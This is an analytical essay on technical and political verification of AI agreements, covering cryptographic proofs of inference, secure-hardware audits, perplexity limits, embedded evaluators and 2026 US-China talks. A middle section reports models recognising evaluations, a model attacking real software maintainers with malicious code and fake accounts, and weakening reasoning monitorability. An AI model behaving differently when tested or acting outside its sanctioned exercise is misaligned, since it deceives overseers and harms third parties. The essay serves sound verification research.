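Arms inspectors have had to work under similar restrictions. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but the two had different warheads. Inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector, which caused little disruption to the host's forces. Under this principle of minimal disclosure, inspectors learn whether the other side complied and as little else as possible. Inspectors of an AI model might learn only its score, or only whether it passed.

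### Fixing which model is meant

The developer first has to commit to a particular model without showing it. It divides the parameters into blocks and hashes each block to get a code. It then hashes the codes in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single code is left, which it publishes. Changing any parameter would change this code. The developer can later show that a block belonged to the model by revealing that block and one code from each level, or about 20 codes for a million blocks.

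With such a commitment, inspectors can check that the model a company tested is the one it later deployed. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that test results may no longer apply if someone has modified the model since the test. But even a trivial update changes the hash completely, so a changed hash doesn't show whether a new test is needed. The hash also can't rule out a second, more capable model that the developer never declared. Inspectors would have to look for that through compute accounting.

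The parameters also only partly determine a model's answers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for a company to provide a cheaper service than it advertises, such as storing the parameters less precisely, cutting the time allowed for reasoning or changing the hidden instructions that precede a user's question. A developer who wanted a model to score low on a dangerous skill could use the same methods, so the commitment has to cover these settings as well.

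### A test inside secure hardware

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that lets a developer and a tester who distrust each other run an evaluation together. The evaluation runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area like the one in the H100.

1. The protected area starts up with published software and creates an encryption key. The processor signs a statement of which software is running and which key it created.
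2. The developer and the tester check the signature. The developer then encrypts the model, and the tester encrypts the questions and the marking program, so that only the protected area can read them.
3. The protected area computes a hash of each item and runs the test in an isolated compartment, where hostile code from either party cannot alter the rest of the system.
4. The only output is an overall score, with a signed statement that links it to the hashes. Both go into a public log.
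5. People who use the model later can ask for a signed statement from the machine running it, and compare the model's hash with the one in the log.

Releasing only one score limits what a dishonest tester could steal. A score from 0 to 1,000 can carry about ten bits, while a large model's parameters take up trillions of bits.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, using 500 questions from each of three standard tests. The protected area ran on an ordinary processor instead of an AI chip and produced fewer than two tokens a second, about a hundredth of the speed of the AI chip they used for comparison. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on the AI chip, $2.61 on a similar ordinary processor without protection, and $5.80 with protection. The slower hardware therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and the protection roughly doubled it again. The researchers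 expect a version on AI chips with built-in protection to cost perhaps five times as much as an unprotected run.

Fitting the model into the available memory required storing its parameters less precisely. The reduced model got 51.4% of the questions right on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the version on the AI chip. The signed score was authentic, but it came from a slightly weaker model than the original. In a test of dangerous skills, that error would favour the developer.

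This method requires both sides to trust the company that made the processor. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a recent test in which a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. One reseller then cut off three providers, apparently including one that runs only on protected hardware. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that anyone broke the hardware, since the leak could have happened elsewhere.

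Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on processors from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. For the United States and China, that might mean one American and one Chinese processor. But both machines would then hold the secret model and the secret questions, so a flaw in either could expose them.

### Replacing the trusted chip with mathematics

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier does not have to trust a manufacturer. The proof shows that the model behind a published commitment produced a certain answer to a certain question, and it reveals nothing else.

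The prover runs the model and commits to every intermediate result. The verifier then makes random checks, which take far less computation than repeating the work. Most of a model's computation consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose the prover says that A × B = C, where each table has n rows and n columns. Repeating the multiplication takes n³ individual multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random list of numbers r and check that A × (B × r) = C × r, which takes 3n². When n is 5,000, that means 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. If the arithmetic uses a finite number system with q values, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/q.

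Proof systems for AI models apply more elaborate versions of this check to every step of the computation. They usually derive the random numbers from a hash of the prover's commitments, so the prover cannot choose convenient ones and nobody has to ask questions live. The prover also uses random numbers to mask the values it reveals, which keeps the parameters secret. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance that one such system accepts a false proof at about one in 10³¹.

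These systems have improved quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the 2024 system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg's system, Sable, proves 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one chip. Per parameter and token, that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

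| System | Method | Largest model | Cost compared with an ordinary run | Hides the parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | Secure hardware | 8 billion parameters | About 48 times the price | Yes, if the hardware is secure |
| Sable | Proof of the whole computation | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the time | No |
| FlashProve | Proof of the whole computation | 400.7 billion | 71 to 93 times the time taken to read a prompt | Yes |

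The costs are only roughly comparable because each project used a different baseline, but they are affordable for a short test. Sable's proof of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems, has about 1.75 million tokens of prompts when each problem comes with eight worked examples. At Sable's rates, proving that a model had processed all the prompts would take about 11 hours on one chip and cost $27, not counting the answers.

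FlashProve could not yet handle that test, because it proves at most 1,024 tokens at a time and those prompts average 1,330. By default, each proof confirms only one token of the answer. At the speed Solberg reports, one chip would take about two and a half hours to confirm every token of a 1,000-token answer this way. An optional setting checks all the tokens at once, but by a looser standard. Evaluations of AI agents are much harder to prove, because an agent may work for hours and produce far more text.

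FlashProve also accepts an answer that someone has cut short. For a customer this is a minor nuisance, but in a weapons test an operator could stop each answer before the dangerous part. The test would need a rule for where an answer ends, and the proof would have to cover that rule. Sable's proofs do cover it, but they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's parameters, so Sable suits models whose parameters are already public.

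### The rounded copy

Both Sable and FlashProve prove the work of a modified copy of the model, not the original. The researchers build the copy to use only whole numbers, because a proof needs exact results and ordinary AI arithmetic introduces rounding differences.

In Solberg's main experiment, the copy and the original agreed on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. For two newer models, the copies scored less than two percentage points below the originals on standard tests. But one copy began 527 of the 1,319 mathematics answers by thinking aloud, whereas the original did so in 92. If rounding can change how a model answers, it might also change how often the model refuses a dangerous request.

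An agreement could deal with this by requiring companies to deploy the same whole-number version they tested. In Solberg's trial with 32 simultaneous users, that version produced text at 58% of the overall speed of a common compressed version. Companies would notice this slowdown, but it is much smaller than the overhead of the proofs, which they would need only for a sample of answers.

Song proposes leaving the original model unchanged and proving that a random sample of its calculations was correct within normal rounding error. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the calculations in a random selection of a model's layers, and did so for a model with 70 billion parameters in a single run. Song's system has so far produced proofs that hide the parameters only for much smaller models. The proof for one with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

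Sampling catches large substitutions much better than small ones. Song's standard settings are designed to catch a provider who falsifies at least half of the computation or half of the answer's tokens, which takes 315 checks. That is enough to show that a company has not swapped in a cheaper model. But in a test of whether a model will help with weapons, changing one paragraph could turn a dangerous answer into a harmless one. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth takes 2,073 checks and makes the proof 6.6 times as much work.

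All these methods have been tested only in the laboratory, never against a government determined to defeat them. The remaining work is mostly for cryptographers and chip engineers, who can agree on what counts as success, whereas AI researchers don't agree on what to conclude about a model from a genuine score.

### When the model recognises the test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. Some of these tests are alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend and respects the limits they set. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

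A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or hide a skill the test is meant to detect. The commitment, the signed score and the proof would all still be correct, because the model did give those answers. Song explicitly excludes a model that strategically shortens its own reasoning, which is one form of this problem, from what a proof can detect. Seismologists did not have this problem with rock, which behaves the same whether or not anyone is recording, although they had to allow for governments that hid explosions.

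If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, inspectors may lose much of their evidence. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 test situations and never misbehaves. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, inspectors can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than 0.3% of similar situations. If it suspects a test in 960 of the 1,000 and behaves well for that reason, only the other 40 count, and the limit rises to about 7%. Even that limit may be too low, because the 40 situations that raised no suspicion may be unusual in other ways.

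The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved well because it suspected a test. A model can consider that possibility without acting on it, and an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, behaved badly while reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July 2026, AISI gave it a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says that this did no real harm.

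When AISI researchers recreated the exercise, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that it often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

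A dangerous result in a test is stronger evidence than a safe one. A model that does something dangerous has shown that it can, whether or not it detected the test, but a model that does nothing dangerous may have behaved safely only because it detected the test. An agreement that bans models with bad results would therefore have better evidence behind it than one that treats good results as proof of safety.

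Experts who accept a result as genuine can also disagree about its cause. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the recreated exercise. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. These two organisations cooperate and publish their methods, whereas rival governments would have less reason to give each other the benefit of the doubt.

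Researchers can often tell that a model suspects a test only because it writes out its reasoning. AISI finds that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A future model might therefore mention tests less often without being any less aware of them.

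Inspectors could rely less on staged tests by examining a sample of what the model does in ordinary use. A record of hashes at the data centre's gateway would help show that the sample was genuine. But the inspectors would be reading customers' messages, which minimal disclosure is meant to prevent. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system that both sides trust might read the messages and report only its conclusion. Both governments would first have to agree on how to evaluate that system.

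### A common yardstick

Governments or companies that want to limit what models can do also need an agreed measure of ability. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

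Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it assigned probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually appeared, the perplexity is exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N). A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower number means better prediction.

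Perplexity is useful for verification because a fixed calculation produces a single number, and nobody has to judge whether an answer was dangerous. Secure hardware could compute it on a secret text and release only the result. The parties would still have to agree on the text and on how to count tokens. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a passage, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has 5.3, although neither predicts the passage better. Measuring per character instead of per token removes this difference.

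Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more capable model.

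Solberg's results offer a little independent support for Kaplan. Converting one model to whole numbers raised its perplexity by 6.6% and lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 1.4 percentage points. Converting another raised its perplexity by only 1.9% but lowered its score by 1.6 points. These changes are small and come from rounding rather than training, so they show only that perplexity and test scores need not move together.

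A limit on perplexity, like the magnitude limit proposed in 1960, would let the parties agree on a measurement while disagreeing about what it means. Seismologists could eventually calibrate magnitude using explosions of known yield, but a model has many abilities that improve at different rates, so there may be no way to convert perplexity to danger. Both companies also have a stake in which measure is chosen, since any limit would first restrict whichever company scored highest on that measure.

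### Assessors inside the company

If no single measure is good enough, outsiders could study a model over months and use their own judgement. They could change the questions when a model seems to recognise them, look at how it was trained and ask employees what they have seen. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks.

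Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

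These arrangements give outsiders a much better chance of finding out what a test score means. They reveal more than a signed score does, and the company has to trust the assessors to keep its secrets. They also depend on the company's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors and negotiated the terms, whereas a bank examiner has authority from the state, and the bank cannot choose the examiner or end the visit.

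The private seismic stations in Kazakhstan had the same weakness because the Soviet government controlled access to them. For a treaty, governments would have to give assessors a right of access that the company could not withdraw, and the other side would need a say in choosing the assessors. A company or its government might accept six people from an American nonprofit but refuse six chosen by a rival state.

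## The US-China talks of 2026 and the demand for verification experts

Only governments could give outside assessors a right of access that a company cannot withdraw. They would need a reason to do so, such as wanting to enforce a limit on AI. In 2026 the leaders of the United States and China met three times, and AI came up each time. They agreed to keep talking, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. These agreements don't limit how much computing either country does or how capable its models may become.

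### What the two governments agreed

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes planned government talks on AI safety as one of the main results of the May summit in Beijing. China announced the talks as a formal outcome, but Washington at first issued no matching statement.

Pressure for regulation grew in September after the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that stricter rules would require cooperation between the United States and China. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), President Trump called the fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China in the AI race, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States.

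On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met China's Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of any AI incident serious enough to count as a national security event. He presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Greer said the talks excluded American export controls on AI chips, the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

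All four officials worked mainly on finance and trade, whereas most of the participants at the Geneva conference of 1958 were scientists. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, attended the summits in Beijing and Washington. But his company had a large commercial stake in US-China relations.

After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both sides had agreed on the wording, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). The Chinese statement, however, called it an AI dialogue. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up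 a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

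Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said there that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders nevertheless agreed to establish some basic safeguards and discussed superintelligence without going into what it means. Xinhua, China's state news agency, described Xi's position in general terms. Its *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions a forthcoming action plan for the whole relationship, and its Russian service adds that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate more, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control.

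Bessent reported the pledge on military AI the day after the meeting. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

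### What there would be to verify

| Subject | What the governments have said | What a check would require |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | They will alert each other to serious AI incidents | Nothing for the channel itself; a duty to report would need a way to find unreported incidents |
| Dialogue | They will exchange views on risks and benefits | Nothing |
| Model testing | Bessent expects an exchange of methods | Nothing, unless one side has to rely on the other's results |
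| Military AI | Humans will take part in major decisions, by the American account | Evidence of who made a decision inside the other side's armed forces |

The incident channel depends on governments knowing what has happened at their own companies. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If a company takes three months to inform a friendly government, a channel between Washington and Beijing will not provide much warning. Requiring companies to report incidents quickly would help more than any of the devices for checking chips. If one side suspected the other of concealing an incident, it would need computer security specialists to trace what happened.

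The military pledge would be much harder to verify. Its scope is unclear, because Bessent mentioned "any" military decision and then "major" military actions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. An outside observer of a missile strike usually can't tell whether an officer or a program chose the target. The same weapon may be able to operate either way, so inspecting it beforehand would not show which way it will be used.

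*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, lists the difficulty of proving negative claims among the main problems of AI verification. A claim that no AI acted alone is a negative claim. The report also predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons, and describes large data centres as a more workable subject. The governments' most specific promise therefore concerns an activity that existing research can do little to check.

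Vice President JD Vance has come closer to asking for a way to verify a pause in AI development. In an interview quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, he said he did not know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. A reliable way to check whether China had paused would remove part of that problem. But Vance did not say the United States would pause if it could verify Chinese compliance, whereas Eisenhower had offered to negotiate once the experts agreed on a monitoring system.

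Britain may also create demand for verification experts. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could require outside experts, depending on who appoints the checkers and what they are allowed to see. A compact that required only companies' reports about their own systems would create little demand for verification researchers, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that such reports do not replace external oversight.

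### The people who could do the work

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which sets out how the two countries might check shared safety commitments. Its twelve authors come from the United States, Britain and China, and include political scientists and lawyers as well as AI researchers. The group could be a successor to the network of test-ban scientists. They recommend turning general goals into concrete, checkable claims, and discuss three approaches.

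- Oversight-based verification
- Proof-based verification
- Infrastructure-based verification

The names roughly match methods already in use or under study. People with access to a company, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, provide oversight. Cryptographic systems such as FlashProve provide proofs. Chips, power meters and network gateways are part of the infrastructure. Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

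Americans and Chinese have already written a text together, which the scientists of Technical Working Group 2 could not do. But the delegates of 1959 spoke for their governments and could commit or embarrass them. Independent authors can agree more easily because less depends on their agreement. They fit Haas's description of an epistemic community fairly well, except that no government has yet asked them for an answer.

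Other groups are also preparing. In April 2026, arms control professionals met in Uppsala, Sweden, for a short period of intensive joint work on AI verification. They have experience with inspections and treaties that most AI researchers lack. In October, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, hosted an expert discussion of practical ways to conduct the US-China dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

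The engineers building prototypes do not yet have a customer. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists claims that its tools might confirm, for instance that a data centre is running a particular model that passed certain tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Because some tools can check several rules and others only one, Amodo asks companies and governments which claims matter most. In 1958, the test-ban negotiations had already given seismologists a specific problem to solve.

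Some designers have tried to avoid the problem by making a system that can check many rules. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes tapping a data centre's network cables and immediately committing to a record of the traffic. Inspectors could later choose samples to examine in a computing centre with no outside connections. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace that centre. The design would let engineers start before governments choose a rule. But the equipment would have to record more than any single rule requires, which makes it harder to persuade the host that it is safe.

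### Money and staff

Nobody seems to have published a total for what governments, companies and donors spend on AI verification, or for how many people work on it, but the field appears to be small. The three experiments of 2026 on recognising training from a chip's own signals had five authors between them. *If you can't trust then verify*, which explains Cankaya's draft design for checks inside a data centre, directs readers to pages where they can volunteer.

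Vela's seismology budget was about $18 million a year, or roughly $200 million at today's prices. That is affordable by the AI industry's standards. Cankaya and colleagues' figures imply that a data centre with 100,000 chips costs more than €2 billion, which is more than ten times the annual cost of a programme as large as Vela's.

The comparison with Vela is slightly unfair to the AI field, because Vela came after governments had started to negotiate. American seismology was also small before Vela, and AI verification could grow just as suddenly. But some of the work, such as bringing secure chips into wide use, would take years however much funding it received. If governments don't fund the research until they need an agreement, they may have to rely on whatever methods exist when they negotiate.

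### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

More money and better instruments might not be enough. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), a professor at Western University in Canada, argues that progress on one part of AI verification can make another part worse. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain size. The agreement would give each country some warning of what the other was doing, without stopping either from training a model.

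Daley first argues that inspectors who check a training run may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. He takes this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is rare. It is worst when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same place. A missile silo has one obvious purpose, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre is as visible as a silo but, like a fermenter, can do many kinds of work.

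Better analysis then reveals more from the same data. Suppose a rule covers only training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A run of 10²⁵ would need no declaration and would take 100,000 H100s about three days. A meter on the site's power supply, installed to find large undeclared runs, could also record each of these smaller runs. After several months, a rival might know how often the company experiments and guess when it is preparing something larger. The rival could also store the readings and analyse them again years later with better AI, so a host has to consider what its data might reveal in the future as well as now.

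Finally, governments have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification and gives the example of decoupling, which means hiding a test in a cavity. This was physically possible, so opponents of a ban could treat any remaining chance of it as decisive, while supporters could stress how hard it was to do. Scientific evidence narrowed the range of reasonable answers, but governments still had to choose among them. Daley expects the same dispute over how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to find, and how soon.

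These problems make one another worse. A host that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, and the stricter checks make the host more afraid of spying.

The history of seismology supports the last part of this argument best, because American weapons laboratories kept raising their standard for a verifiable ban. It also shows that governments can escape the cycle. In 1988, the Soviet Union and the United States allowed measurements at their test sites that were about as intrusive as monitoring gets. Relations had improved, and both governments wanted the Threshold Test Ban Treaty enough to accept the risk.

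Cryptography may weaken the first link in the cycle. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the United States and China could check a treaty by running agreed code on private data and sharing only the result. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway follows a similar principle. Daley agrees that such methods can limit what a single message reveals, but he doubts anyone has shown that a whole monitoring system can do this against a hostile government, which could combine the results with satellite images, job advertisements and information from spies. His objection is strong for power meters, which reveal something about every computing job, but weaker for a proof that gives a single yes or no.

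Daley also says his agreement makes sense only if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. American officials do not seem to meet that condition. After Shenzhen, Bessent said keeping a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. A government that believes this has less reason to trade information about its own training runs for information about its rival's.

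### Testing before there is a treaty

Scientists can do some of this work before governments agree on anything, as the Group of Scientific Experts did with its worldwide trials. Daley cites the group as evidence that joint testing can come before an agreement, but he thinks twenty years would be too long for AI verification. He suggests short rounds of testing that could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Testers would agree on the likely methods of cheating beforehand, disclose who paid them and publish how uncertain their results were. They would measure both what each method detects and what it reveals about the host.

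*Verification for International AI Governance* similarly predicts that early research will reduce the costs and security concerns of a later agreement. The dialogue's planned exchange on testing models could be a forum for this research, although Bessent described it only as an exchange of methods.

A modest first exercise would not require either country to reveal much. Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp all used Nvidia's H200, which is also the most advanced chip that Nvidia may sell to China under licence. American and Chinese researchers could run the same openly available model on their own H200s, disguise some training, and see whether their detectors agreed. Both sides would then have a common set of error rates before anyone needed them to defend a position. In 1959 the American and Soviet sides had no common figures, and each adopted the ones that suited its government.

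The results might not carry over to the data centres that matter most. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200, because China is trying to develop its own chips. Rahman and Tajdari's detector worked well on types of chip it had not been trained on, but Nvidia made all of them. The researchers would eventually need companies or governments to give them access to Chinese chips and to clusters of thousands of chips.

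Even a successful programme can leave governments to decide whether verification is good enough. Doubts about verification helped defeat the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the US Senate despite the work of the Group of Scientific Experts. Joint tests can help two governments agree on an instrument's error rate, but either can still decide that the rate is too high.

### Researchers, companies and who should lead

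Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI researchers must help lead arms control for military AI because the field lacks physical measurements like the ones nuclear inspectors use. If no instrument can show that a system is dangerous, people who understand such systems have to help define what a rule forbids and what would count as evidence. Diplomats working alone might choose a rule that sounds clear but nobody can check. The pledge on military AI may turn out to be an example.

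The argument is more persuasive for writing rules than for running inspections, where other specialists can do much of the work. For military AI, officers who know how orders travel from headquarters to a weapon may matter as much as people who train models. The Geneva talks of 1958 are also a warning against leaving scientists to decide how much risk of cheating to accept in a treaty.

Much of the necessary knowledge also belongs to companies. Meta, for instance, can measure the power use of a large training cluster, whereas Kimpson, Baker and Graham had to simulate it. Seismologists often depended on military money too, but many worked at universities and could learn what they needed from earthquakes, without relying on company data.

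Governments could bypass independent researchers and consult AI companies directly. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported before the September talks that American officials intended to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Company engineers know the systems well and could start quickly, but their employers would gain or lose from the rules the engineers helped write. Nvidia and its industry association have given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible, which shows why a government might want a second opinion.

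Beijing has little reason to accept Nvidia's word about a chip or Anthropic's word about a model, and Washington would feel the same about Chinese companies. Independent researchers know less than the companies do, but they could be useful because both governments might accept their findings. NORSAR had this role in the dispute over Lop Nur, but it had its own instruments and decades of recordings. AI researchers would need access to data centres to check a company's claims in the same way. Daley's proposed agreement would have national laws require laboratories and cloud companies to keep tamper-evident records, which a joint technical body would examine. Nothing the two governments agreed in 2026 commits them to pass those laws or staff that body.
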